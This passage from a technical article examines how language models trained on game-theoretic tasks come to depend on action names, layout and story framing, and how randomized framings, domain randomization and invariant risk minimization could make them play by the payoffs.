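With the game reward, the model learned to defect. In a separate run, Tennant and colleagues reversed the names from the start, so that "action1" meant defecting. The model cooperated slightly more at first but again ended up defecting nearly 100 per cent of the time. The reward could therefore teach a model to defect under either name. Each model was still trained on only one assignment of names, so the names were not randomized.

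When the actions were renamed "action3" and "action4" after training, the models behaved much as they did with the original names. They may have been following the payoffs, but a model that went by order would behave the same way, because "action3" took the place of "action1" in the table and also has the lower number.

When the two original action names were swapped, the models trained on the game reward kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperating, so they scored very well on the measures of morality. The morally trained models scored worse because they also kept choosing the same names as before.

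Tennant and colleagues then rearranged the table, again using the new names. Reordering only the rows or only the columns made little difference. When they reordered both, the models trained with the game reward cooperated as often as they had previously defected. The payoffs were the same, so position in the table must have influenced the choice. Perhaps the models combined several cues, including the numbers in the names, and two cues had to be reversed to change the answer.

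Tennant and colleagues also found that each model made generally similar choices in five games with different payoff tables. The model with the utilitarian reward cooperated almost every time, even in a game where each player gets 4 if both defect and only 1 if both cooperate.

The trained behavior also appeared in prompts without payoffs. One prompt only told the model to choose "action3" or "action4", another mentioned a game with another player, and a third also gave that player's last move. When the prompt mentioned a game, most of the models gave one of the two names more than 80 per cent of the time. The deontological model was very likely to choose "action3", which stood for cooperating in the other tests. Tennant and colleagues suggest that its moral training may have spread to anything described as a game, but note that it may simply have learned to pick the lower number.

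When the prompt stated the payoffs in sentences instead of a table and called the other player a friend, the models chose much as they had before. Their choices were closer to random in a story about two flatmates deciding whether to clean, which gave no numbers, though they still leaned toward defecting after training on the game reward and toward cooperating after training on a moral one.

These results fit the underdetermination argument well, but they come from a small model that could write only two tokens and so could not reason before answering. Tennant and colleagues also present most of the results as charts, without exact rates. The untrained model often failed to give a permitted answer to the table prompt, so we can't tell how much training changed its sensitivity to wording. The payoff table also never changed in training, so the models could do just as well without reading it.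 To teach a model to follow payoffs, a trainer has to vary the payoffs as well as the names.

Varying the names may make training less stable and the model's behavior less consistent. Tennant and colleagues tried other pairs of names, including single letters, digits and random strings, but chose "action1" and "action2" because they gave the most stable training and the most consistent behavior.

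### When randomized framings guarantee consistent play

Under some conditions, maximizing reward does require a model to play consistently. Suppose the trainer draws a game *g* and, independently of its payoffs, a framing *f* from a fixed list, where every game and every framing has a positive probability. Suppose also that the prompt states the payoffs, each game has a single best action against the other player, and the other player ignores the framing. Then every policy that maximizes average reward is payoff-invariant on the framings in the list.

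To prove this, let *q*(*b* | *g*) be the probability that the other player takes action *b* in game *g*. The expected payoff of action *a* is

*U*(*a*, *g*) = Σ_b *q*(*b* | *g*) *u*(*a*, *b*, *g*),

where *u*(*a*, *b*, *g*) is the entry in the payoff table. The framing appears nowhere in this formula. Writing π(*a* | *g*, *f*) for the probability of the underlying action after translating the names back, the average reward is

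*J*(π) = Σ_g Σ_f *P*(*g*) *P*(*f*) Σ_a π(*a* | *g*, *f*) *U*(*a*, *g*).

For each pair of game and framing, the last sum is a weighted average of the expected payoffs. It cannot exceed the payoff of the best action, and it equals that payoff only if the policy takes the best action with probability 1. Every pair has a positive probability, so taking any other action in even one pair lowers the total. A policy that maximizes *J* must therefore take the best action in every framing of every game. Since the best action depends only on the game, the policy is invariant.

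The proof only needs every game to appear in every framing at least occasionally. Full independence of game and framing matters for how the model learns. In the two-cue example, it keeps the label weight from growing at the start.

The result applies to policies that reach the maximum reward, but a language model in training only approaches it. Suppose a model plays the Prisoner's Dilemma correctly in 99 of 100 equally common framings and always cooperates in the other. Against a player who cooperates half the time, it earns 1.5 points less per game in that framing than it would by defecting, which lowers its average across all framings by 0.015 points. Such a small loss would be hard to see in a noisy training curve, so a trainer should look at the reward in each framing separately.

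### What happens when a condition fails

Suppose the friend story always comes with a Stag Hunt against a trusting partner, and the business story always comes with a Prisoner's Dilemma. A model can then earn the maximum reward by cooperating with friends and defecting in business, without using the payoffs. A model that learns this rule will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma between friends, as GPT-4 did. Changing the action names within each story won't help, because the story alone still identifies the right action.

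A collection of realistic scenarios could easily have this flaw. Even without planning it, writers may tend to describe arms races as Prisoner's Dilemmas and joint projects as Stag Hunts. The proof requires only a few exceptions to this pattern, but learning may require more. In the two-cue example with weights of 1 and 2, the label weight would keep growing if the label were misleading in only 2 per cent of prompts. CoinRun agents did much better when 2 per cent of levels were randomized, so the toy example doesn't show what share of exceptions a real model needs.

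If two actions are equally good, reward does not favor a consistent choice between them. In Matching Pennies against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, heads and tails both win half the time. A model can always play heads in one framing and always tails in another without lowering its expected reward, so training on reward alone can leave such habits in place.

If the other player responds to the framing, the best action may differ between framings. In the Stag Hunt, if a partner hunts the stag only in the friend story, stag is the better choice in that story and hare is the better choice in the others. A model that trains against a copy of itself may face such a partner from the start.

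Finally, the result does not show how the model will handle framings outside the list. The model may have learned to compare payoffs, which would help it handle a new framing, but it could also have learned a separate rule for each framing it met. Both approaches earn the same reward in training.

### When every answer in a group is the same

Even when all the conditions hold, GRPO can be slow to correct a strong habit, because it compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model cooperates 98.7 per cent of the time in the friend version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The probability that it cooperates in all eight answers in a group is 0.987⁸, or about 90 per cent. When that happens, every advantage is zero, so only about one group in ten can help correct the habit.

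The same model may defect every time in the business version and earn more reward there. But GRPO never compares answers across the two prompts, so this difference in reward doesn't correct how the model plays the friend version.

When one of eight answers defects against a cooperating player, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each cooperating answer gets about −0.38. This strong correction should eventually weaken the habit. But when the model cooperates 99.9 per cent of the time, fewer than one group of eight in a hundred contains a defection, and at 100 per cent none does.

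Larger groups make a useful comparison more likely. With 64 answers per prompt and the original defection rate, about 57 per cent of groups would contain a defection. The model may also carry over what it learns from other framings, since the same network handles every prompt.

### What the penalty for drifting preserves

The KL penalty creates a different problem, because it holds the model close to its starting behavior on each prompt. Let π₀ be the starting policy. Fix one prompt, and let *R*(*y*) be the expected reward of answer *y*. The probabilities must sum to 1, so we add a multiplier λ for that constraint. Setting the derivative of the reward minus the KL penalty with respect to π(*y*) to zero gives

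*R*(*y*) − β[log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Solving for π(*y*) gives the optimal policy

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this short proof, but the result is much older. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived policies of this form in the 2000s, and language model researchers largely rediscovered them.

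All answers that choose the same action have the same expected reward, whatever reasoning precedes the choice. We can therefore add up their probabilities and apply the formula to the actions themselves. If defecting pays Δ more than cooperating, then

log-odds of defecting after training = log-odds before training + Δ/β.

The payoffs are the same in every framing, so the added term Δ/β is the same too. If two framings start with different log-odds, the same difference remains at the optimum. Randomizing the framing does not change this, because the formula applies to each prompt separately.

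Realistic starting values come from LLaMa-2's play in Lorè and Heydari's Prisoner's Dilemma, where its log-odds of defecting were 3.38 in the business story and −2.35 in the friend story. Against a player who cooperates half the time, Δ is 1.5. The table gives the optimal rate of defection under a strong and a weak penalty.

| | Business story | Friend story |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96.7% | 8.7% |
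| Strong penalty (β = 1.5) | 98.8% | 20.6% |
| Weak penalty (β = 0.1) | more than 99.99% | more than 99.99% |

The strong penalty adds only 1 to the log-odds of defecting, so the model still cooperates most of the time in the friend story. The weak penalty adds 15, which makes the difference between the stories too small to notice. But the model would still cooperate about three times in a million in the friend story and once in a hundred million in the business story. The odds of defecting remain about 300 times higher in the business story, as they were before training.

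A weak penalty removes most of the sensitivity to wording when one action is clearly better, but leaves it in place when the payoffs are close. If defecting pays only 0.1 more than cooperating, Δ/β is 1 under the weak penalty, and the optimal rates are again 98.8 and 20.6 per cent. If the two actions pay the same, the starting preference remains in full, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that reducing β does not help.

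Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that GRPO's way of scaling rewards and estimating the penalty changes the policy that training settles on. For groups of two answers, they find that the better answer ends up with at least a certain probability, however rare it was at the start.

Their analysis lets us repeat the LLaMa-2 calculation for this case. We use groups of two, have both answers face the same move by the other player, and set β to 0.04, the default that Vojnovic and Yun cite for a popular training library. Defection would settle at about 99.9 per cent in the business story and 96.4 per cent in the friend story. The difference in log-odds shrinks from 5.7 to 3.4, so GRPO reduces the effect of wording without eliminating it. Training could take a long time to reach these rates if the model has a strong habit of cooperating, because on a prompt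 with 98.7 per cent cooperation, only about 2.6 per cent of pairs contain both actions.

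## How would randomizing names and stories during training work?

Roboticists faced a similar problem before anyone trained language models on games. A robot trained in a simulator can come to depend on details of the simulation, such as the color of a table, that have nothing to do with its task. Domain randomization randomly changes those details throughout training, so relying on them no longer helps. Framing randomization would do the same with the names, stories and layout of a game.

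### Random textures and a robot hand

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks entirely on simulated scenes to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. For each scene, they randomly chose plain colors, gradients or checkerboards for the objects, table, floor and robot, without trying to make them realistic. They also moved the camera and lights and placed up to ten irrelevant objects in the scene. They reasoned that if the simulated scenes varied enough, a real one might look to the network like "just another variation".

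On real webcam images, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 centimeters on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimeters in simulation. A robot using two of the most reliable networks picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy dropped significantly when training used fewer than 1,000 textures. When training left out irrelevant objects, the error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimeters, even though the textures still varied. By analogy, randomizing only the action names may not teach a model to disregard the story.

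In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI randomized the simulator's appearance and its physics, including friction, gravity, the size of the cube and delays in the robot's movements. Finding suitable ranges by hand had taken months in their earlier work, so they automated it. Training starts in a single environment based on measurements of the real robot. The algorithm repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. It widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly.

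The real hand then made ten attempts with each policy. With hand-chosen ranges, it never completed half of a full scramble. With the best automatically trained policy, it completed half in 60 per cent of attempts and the whole scramble in 20 per cent. But this policy had trained for months on more computing power. After the same two weeks of training as the hand-tuned policy, a policy trained with automatic ranges also never completed half. A simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, gives better evidence for the method. With equal training, policies averaged 13.3 successes in a row with automatic ranges and 2.7 with hand-chosen ranges.

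### When does training in simulation carry over?

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, analyzed an ideal case in which training finds the policy with the highest average reward across all the simulators. They measured how much less reward this policy earns in the real world than the best possible policy there. They assumed that one of the simulators matches the real world, though nobody knows which. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) makes the same assumption.

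In one step of their argument, they suppose that there are *M* equally likely simulators and that some policy has a shortfall of at most *C* in each. The policy with the highest average reward then has an average shortfall of at most *C*, so its shortfalls add up to at most *M* × *C*. No shortfall can be negative, so none can exceed *M* × *C*, including the one in the simulator that matches the real world.

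The same reasoning works for games. If a framing *f* comes up with probability *P*(*f*) and the model loses ε points per game on average across all framings, it loses at most ε/*P*(*f*) points per game on average in that framing. The model in the previous section that played correctly in 99 of 100 framings reaches this limit in the remaining one. For a framing outside the training list, *P*(*f*) is zero and the argument gives no limit.

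Chen and colleagues also consider infinitely many simulators, which is closer to the case of stories. Their result then requires a positive probability of drawing a simulator close to the real world, and a trained policy that earns similar rewards in simulators that are close together. Without these conditions, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of steps, which is the worst possible rate. There is no agreed measure of distance between stories, and small changes in wording can have large effects, as with the persona formats that changed GPT-5.2's play.

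Their positive results depend on the policy having memory. A robot can't see friction, so the policy has to infer it from what happens when the robot moves. With finitely many simulators and a policy with memory, the total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step shrinks. A one-off game with its payoffs in the prompt is simpler, because the model doesn't have to infer the payoffs.

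### A procedure for games

Random textures resemble framings more closely than random friction does. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) treats each image as depending on something relevant, *x*, such as an object's position, and something irrelevant, *e*, such as its texture. If the simulator draws the two independently and the right answer depends only on *x*, training encourages predictions that ignore *e*. The procedure below applies this pattern to games, with the payoff table as *x* and the framing as *e*.

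```
for each training prompt:
    type   = draw a game type
    u      = draw a payoff table of that type
    u      = permute its actions and players at random
    story  = draw a story          (without looking at u)
    names  = draw action names     (without looking at u or story)
    order  = draw an order for the options and outcomes
    format = draw a grid, a list or sentences
    prompt = write(u, story, names, order, format)
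    while a separate reader cannot recover u from prompt:
        prompt = write(u, story, names, order, format)

    for k = 1 to 8:
        answer[k] = model(prompt)
        action[k] = translate(answer[k], names)
        reward[k] = expected payoff of action[k]
    update the model on the 8 answers and rewards
```

An answer that names neither action gets a reward below every payoff in the table. The opponent's rule does not depend on the framing, which is one of the conditions for the invariance result in the previous section.

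Names and order need separate draws because a model can be biased toward a particular name or a particular position. Shuffling the order alone would not have removed the preference for the letter "A" that Sobotka and colleagues found. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses separate draws in testing. It assigns each trial one of six pairs of letters, then shuffles in each round which letter stands for which action and which comes first.

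The pool of names should also include loaded words. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger of four models cooperated in nearly every Prisoner's Dilemma in which the actions were named "Cooperate" and "Defect", even when the payoffs or the surrounding text changed. When the actions were named "Circle" and "Square", all four models played an erratic mixture of the two. Training with only neutral names would not directly correct the reaction to "Cooperate".

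The procedure draws the type of game before it draws the payoffs. If all eight payoffs in a two-by-two table were drawn independently from the same range, only one table in 144 would be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Some training methods already use parts of this procedure. *GIFT* (2026) trains on matrix games with transformed payoffs and several prompt templates, and *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) draws a new payoff table at every step.

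### One Prisoner's Dilemma in three framings

In the same Prisoner's Dilemma as before, against an opponent who cooperates half the time, defecting earns 3 on average and cooperating earns 1.5. The table tracks one answer in each of three framings.

| | No story | Two firms | Two friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for cooperating | J | north | F |
| Name for defecting | F | south | J |
| Option listed first | J | south | J |
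| Model's role | player 1 | second firm | first friend |
| Format of the payoffs | grid | sentences | list |
| Model's answer | F | south | F |
| Action after translation | defects | defects | cooperates |
| Reward | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

The model answers "F" in the first and third framings, but "F" stands for a different action in each and earns a different reward. Suppose that in each of these framings, six of the model's eight answers are "F" and two are "J". Without a story, GRPO gives each "F" an advantage of about +0.58 and each "J" about −1.73. In the story about friends, the signs reverse. The two updates change the preference for "F" by equal amounts in opposite directions, so they cancel out, while the action with the higher payoff gets a positive advantage in both framings.

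The procedure rewards each answer with its expected payoff because using a single sampled move by the other player could teach the model the wrong choice. In the Stag Hunt from the first section, suppose the other hunter goes for the stag 60 per cent of the time. Hunting the stag then earns 2.4 on average, and hunting hares earns 2.6. If the trainer instead drew one move by the other hunter for each group of eight answers, stag would be the better choice in 60 per cent of groups. A wrong choice loses 2 points when the other hunter goes for hares and only 1 point otherwise, but GRPO would remove this difference by rescaling the rewards within each group. The model would therefore learn to hunt the stag, even though it earns less on average.

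### Checking and balancing the stories

Stories need checking because the person or language model that writes them can get the payoffs wrong, whereas a program can fill a template without errors. The basic check comes from the definition of a payoff-equivalent framing given by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues. A separate reader, a person or another model, fills in a payoff table from the prompt alone. A program then translates the action names back and compares all eight numbers with the original table.

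This check catches a missing or altered number, but a story can pass it and still imply a payoff that the numbers leave out. The two friends in the first section had promised to proofread each other's theses, and a reader may reasonably think that breaking a promise is worse than the numbers show. A second reader should look for reasons to act against the stated payoffs, such as promises, laws, future meetings or harm to outsiders. The writer can then remove them or state that the payoffs already include them, though a model might learn to follow the numbers only when that statement appears.

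Rejecting bad prompts can also make the story depend on the game. Suppose the writer often fails to turn a Prisoner's Dilemma between friends into a convincing story. If the program discards each failure and draws a new combination, friends will appear mostly in games that are easier to write stories for, such as the Stag Hunt, and the model can learn that pattern. To avoid this, the procedure rewrites the same combination until it passes. If the writer keeps failing, repairing the story by hand is better than dropping the combination.

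A simple way to balance the collection is to use every story with every type of game equally often. With 20 stories and six types of game, that makes 120 combinations. The trainer can then delete the payoffs from the finished prompts and train a small classifier to guess the better action from the remaining text. If the classifier does better than chance on new prompts, the wording still contains clues to the better action.

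Some combinations will sound odd, such as an arms race in which each side does best by disarming, whatever the other does. The success of checkerboard tables in robot vision suggests that odd examples can still be useful. However, a strange story may mislead a reader in ways that a strange texture doesn't.

### Holding out whole families of stories

If the training prompts include two firms exchanging goods, a model may pass a test with two bakeries exchanging flour by treating the bakeries as firms. A convincing test needs a kind of story that was left out of training entirely. The table lists four tests in order of difficulty for a model trained on the two-firm story. Each test uses newly drawn payoffs.

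| Held out from training | Example |
|---|---|
| A wording | the same two firms in a paraphrase |
| A story | two bakeries exchanging flour |
| A family of stories | two climbers sharing a rope, with no other sports or expeditions in training |
| A family, with its names and format | the climbers, with new action names and payoffs in a format not used in training |

If the model does well on the first two tests and badly on the third, it has learned to handle business stories rather than stories in general. The trainer should repeat the experiment, holding out a different family each time, because one family may be unusually easy.

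The number of held-out families matters more than the number of prompts in each. Ten thousand prompts about climbers measure the model's play in that family precisely, but they provide little evidence about its play in other families. If a model failed in one family out of ten, a test on five randomly chosen families would miss the problem 59 per cent of the time. The test would need 29 families to reduce that chance to below 5 per cent.

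### Agents trained on irrelevant details

Two recent studies of language model agents give some idea of what to expect, although neither involves payoff tables. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO in one text environment at a time and tested it in others. The environments were household tasks (ALFWorld), a shopping site (WebShop), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban) and a science laboratory (SciWorld). In some runs, they added irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall was blue, to the descriptions in half of the training episodes. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same.

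The table gives average success rates, in per cent, in the three environments left out of each training run. The starting model had already been trained on example runs from every environment except Sokoban.

| Training environment | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
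| Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

Compared with ordinary training, adding irrelevant text raised these averages by 7.0, 33.4 and 5.7 per cent. But two of the gains were little more than one percentage point, and all three models still did worse in the other environments than before training, so the text only reduced the damage from narrow training. Too much irrelevant text made the training task hard to learn. Liu and colleagues also found that letting the model reason step by step was important for keeping its performance in other environments, which suggests that trainers of game-playing models should allow reasoning too.

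In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments with different interfaces, then tested them in all five. Scores rose by averages of about 51 and 41 points in the training environment, but by only 3.3 and 3.4 points in the other four.

Xi and colleagues attribute one of the failures to the model's dependence on a list of available actions, which BabyAI, a grid world, shows at every step. After training on BabyAI, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on WebShop fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Training on another environment first did not prevent the drop. A model that had trained on TextCraft, a crafting game, scored 38.3 on WebShop, but further training on BabyAI lowered its score to 23.0. A similar habit could form in games if every training prompt ended with the two permitted answers,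 so the format of the answer should vary too.

Xi and colleagues also trained on a mixture of all five environments and got strong results in each. But this left no unseen environment to test on, so the results can't show whether variety helps a model in a new one.

### Arbitrary labels before games

Researchers have already trained language models with arbitrary labels in place of meaningful ones. A model can often classify a film review as "positive" or "negative" without using the worked examples in its prompt, because it has already learned what those words mean. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) replaced such labels with random words, numbers and strings, so that the model had to infer their meaning from the examples. They trained Google's Flan-PaLM models on correct answers, without reinforcement learning, using 22 datasets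 and about 30,000 symbols. They then tested the models on 11 other datasets, with symbols that weren't used in training.

When the test prompts had neither instructions nor meaningful labels, accuracy rose from 44.2 to 52.8 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 58.1 to 63.6 per cent for the 540-billion-parameter model. The models' skill at using arbitrary labels therefore carried over to new labels and new tasks.

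A harder test swapped the labels, so that the examples marked positive reviews as "negative" and the reverse. None of the training prompts had done this. Training with meaningless labels raised accuracy by 26.5 to 34.0 points, depending on model size, but average accuracy was still not significantly better than guessing. The models thus relied less on the words' usual meanings but still could not reliably set them aside. This is another reason to include "cooperate" and "defect" among the training names, with each word sometimes naming one action and sometimes the other.

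Symbol tuning lowered the smallest model's accuracy on tasks with meaningful labels, by 6.3 points when the prompt included instructions and by 7.3 points when it didn't. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training may have overridden some of the model's prior knowledge. The larger models improved slightly on the same tests. A trainer who randomizes the wording of games should check for a similar loss on ordinary tasks, especially with small models.

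### How far does the analogy with robots go?

Stories have no natural scale that an algorithm can widen a little at a time, as it can with friction. A trainer can instead list features that stories differ in, such as the relationship between the players, the setting and the tone, and add new combinations as the model masters the old ones. Akkaya and colleagues found that policies learned more slowly when they faced wide ranges from the start, so a gradual approach may help with stories too. Their method begins with a single environment, but it would be a mistake to begin with a single framing, because fixed labels give the model a habit that later training has to undo, as in the two-cue example from the previous section. It would be safer to randomize names, order and payoffs from the beginning and add stories gradually.

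Even then, the list of features only includes what its author thought of. If a language model writes the stories, it will probably reuse the same few plots. The assumption that the real world is among the simulators is hard to defend even for a robot hand. For everything that users might write about conflicts and bargains, it is a hope, and only tests on held-out families can show how justified it is.

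A large model might also learn a separate response to each story. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that a policy learns to adapt when its training environments are too varied for a network of limited size to memorize a solution for each. A modern language model has far more capacity than it would need to memorize responses to a few hundred stories. The best protection is to draw new payoffs every time a story appears, so that the right action keeps changing and the model can't succeed by memorizing one action per story. It could still learn to read the payoffs separately in each story, and that skill might fail in a new one. The sharp drop in accuracy below 1,000 textures is a reason not to rely on a few dozen stories, although the number may not carry over from images to text.

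The robot hand is a further reason for doubt, because its policy learned to recognize the variation. After the policy had handled the cube for a while, a small network could predict from the policy's memory, with over 80 per cent accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. When Akkaya and colleagues erased the memory partway through a trial, the next turn of the cube took longer. The policy was adapting to each environment, as one would expect from the theory of Chen and colleagues.

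Recognizing the cube's size helped the robot, because the best grip depends on it. In a game with balanced framings and an opponent who ignores them, recognizing the story doesn't increase the reward, because the best action is the same in every story. But it doesn't reduce the reward either. A model could learn to recognize the style of the training prompts, play by the payoffs there, and return to its earlier behavior when a user describes a similar conflict in an ordinary email. A trainer can make this less likely by including prompts that read like real messages, and can test for it by keeping some of those prompts out of training.

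## What do invariant risk minimization and consistency penalties add?

Framing randomization helps only with the wording that a trainer thinks to vary. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is for cases where nobody knows in advance which cues are misleading. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed comparing training data from several sources and relying only on cues that mean the same thing in all of them. Consistency penalties are useful when the trainer already has pairs of prompts that should lead to the same choice.

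### A cue whose reliability varies

Suppose a program has to tell cows from camels in photos. Most of the cows it sees in training stand in green pastures, so it can learn to recognize grass and then fail on a cow on a beach. But if 80 per cent of the cow photos from one country show pasture and 90 per cent of those from another do, the difference suggests that the background is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Ordinary training discards this information because it pools the photos and minimizes the average error. Arjovsky and colleagues keep the sources separate and call each one an environment.

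Their main experiment, Colored MNIST, used images of handwritten digits, but it translates easily into games. Suppose every prompt contains two cues to which of two actions is better. One is a rough reading of the payoffs, which is right 75 per cent of the time in every kind of story. The other is the name "share", which belongs to the better action in 90 per cent of business stories and 80 per cent of stories about friends, but in only 10 per cent of the test stories, which are about climbers. The two cues' errors are independent. The table gives the probability that the payoff cue is right.

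| | Business | Friends | Climbers (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues favor the same action | 96.4% | 92.3% | 25.0% |
| The cues disagree | 25.0% | 42.9% | 96.4% |
| All prompts, ignoring the name | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

In a business story, for example, the payoff cue is right and the name wrong with probability 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075, and the reverse happens with probability 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225, so the payoff cue is right in 25 per cent of disagreements. Across equal numbers of business and friend stories, it is right in only 35 per cent of disagreements. Ordinary training therefore produces a model that follows the name. That model is right 85 per cent of the time in training and 10 per cent in the test, while a model that ignores the name is right 75 per cent of the time in both.

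Only the last row has the same value in both training stories, and IRM looks for features with this property.

### The two-level definition and the practical penalty

IRM divides a model into two parts. The first, Φ, turns a prompt into features, and the second, *w*, turns the features into a prediction. Write *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ) for the average error in environment *e*. The task is to choose Φ and *w* to

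minimize Σₑ *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ), provided that *w* is the best possible predictor from Φ in every training environment *e*.

The problem has two levels because the condition itself contains a minimization for each environment. Features that include both cues fail the condition because, when the cues disagree, the best predictor has to give the payoff cue a 25 per cent chance of being right in business stories and a 43 per cent chance in stories about friends, and one *w* cannot do both. Features that include only the payoff cue meet the condition. Features that contain no information would also meet it, but they lead to a larger total error.

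Solving this exactly is difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. Their practical version, IRMv1, minimizes

Σₑ [ *R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of *R*ᵉ(*w* × Φ) at *w* = 1)² ].

Here Φ produces the prediction, and *w* is a number that multiplies it and stays fixed at 1. The first term is the ordinary error. The slope in the second term shows whether the error in environment *e* would fall if all the predictions became slightly stronger or weaker. If the slope is zero in every environment, none of them needs a different multiplier. The number λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

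In a simple example of the penalty, the better action is coded as +1 or −1, and the error is half the squared difference between the prediction and this code. The best prediction from the payoff cue is +0.5 or −0.5, and its slope is zero in both training stories. The best prediction from the name is +0.7 or −0.7. Its slope is −0.07 in business stories, where the prediction is too close to zero, and +0.07 in stories about friends, where it is too far from zero. The errors in the two stories add up to 0.51 for the name and 0.75 for the payoff cue. The penalty adds 0.0098 × λ to the name's total, so the payoff cue has the lower total only if λ is above about 24.5.

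In the original experiment, the model classified digits as 0–4 or 5–9. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the digits and colored each one red or green, with the same percentages as above. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

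A model that ignores color can reach at most 75 per cent accuracy on average. IRM came fairly close, although nobody had specified that color was the problem. Removing the color worked even better, and randomizing the framing is more like removing the color than like IRM.

### What counts as an environment in a game?

The obvious way to apply IRM to framings is to treat each story as an environment. If the trainer randomizes the names independently of the payoffs, the action called "share" is the better one half the time in every story, and the payoff cue is right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the name agrees with it. Ordinary training already teaches the model to follow the payoff cue. The IRM penalty is zero for such a model, so adding the penalty does not change the optimum. This matches the earlier result that maximizing reward leads to invariant play when framings are independent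 of payoffs. IRM is mainly useful when a trainer has existing prompts whose wording is correlated with the payoffs, such as records of real negotiations, and cannot rebalance them.

Even then, the strength of the correlation between the name and the better action has to vary across kinds of story. Suppose "share" were the better action in 85 per cent of both business and friend stories. When the payoff cue and the name disagreed, the payoff cue would be right 34.6 per cent of the time in both kinds of story, so nothing in the data would show that the name is unreliable.

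The problem is harder when the misleading cue is the story itself. Suppose that every business story is a Prisoner's Dilemma, every story about friends is a Stag Hunt with a trusting partner, and each kind of story is treated as an environment. The condition on *w* compares environments only where the same feature values occur in both. If Φ records which story it is reading, no value occurs in two environments, so a separate rule for each story satisfies the condition. The trainer would do better to treat each source of prompts as an environment. If two writers both write about friends, and cooperating is the better action in 90 per cent of one writer's stories and 80 per cent of the other's, the story has the same role as the name did above.

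Games also lack the noise of Colored MNIST, since a payoff table and the opponent's strategy together determine the better action exactly. In the dialogue that ends the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, a fictional student concludes that ordinary training is especially useful when some predictor makes no errors, although it may need data from many environments. The absence of noise is a difficulty for IRM, because a rule that combines payoffs with names can also be right in every training prompt. The condition on *w* therefore does not rule out using the names. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a remedy by Ahuja and colleagues, who add a limit on how much information the features may carry.

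If the trainer used the negative of the expected reward as the error in reinforcement learning, the penalty would vanish for any model that is nearly certain of its choices, whichever cue it follows, because raising a probability that is already 99.99 per cent hardly changes the reward. The penalty would work better with the error in predicting the better action, which a program can compute from the payoff table.

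### How many environments does IRM need?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied data with two kinds of features. Some features have the same relation to the right answer in every environment. The others, called environmental features, relate to it in ways that change between environments. If the data are a linear mixture of the two kinds, IRM finds the right predictor only when there are more training environments than environmental features.

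IRM can still rely on misleading features if there are too few environments. Suppose a predictor uses a weighted sum of the environmental features. For one *w* to be best in every environment, the weights must satisfy one equation per environment. With 20 environments and 30 features, there are 20 equations for 30 unknowns, so some combination of misleading features meets IRM's condition. Using that combination also lowers the training error, so IRM's optimum depends on it. A collection of stories could easily differ in 30 ways that matter, and the trainer would then need at least 31 environments, each with its own pattern of correlations.

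Invariant risk minimization can fail more severely if the mixture isn't linear. For this case, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that matches the correct one on nearly all the training data but uses the misleading features on anything far from it. Its penalty is so small that it scores almost the same as the correct predictor on the training objective. In a distant environment where the correlations are reversed, it is almost always wrong. A language model with the same flaw would play by the payoffs in familiar stories and by the labels in unfamiliar ones. If the training environments covered the possible ones well enough to rule this out, Rosenfeld and colleagues would expect ordinary training to do just as well.

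This shows that a bad solution exists, but not that training would find it. Arjovsky and colleagues had acknowledged that they had no guarantee for the nonlinear case. Two environments were enough in their experiment on Colored MNIST, a dataset of digits, but that dataset has only one misleading feature, so the result is weak evidence about collections of stories.

### Where the practical penalty goes wrong

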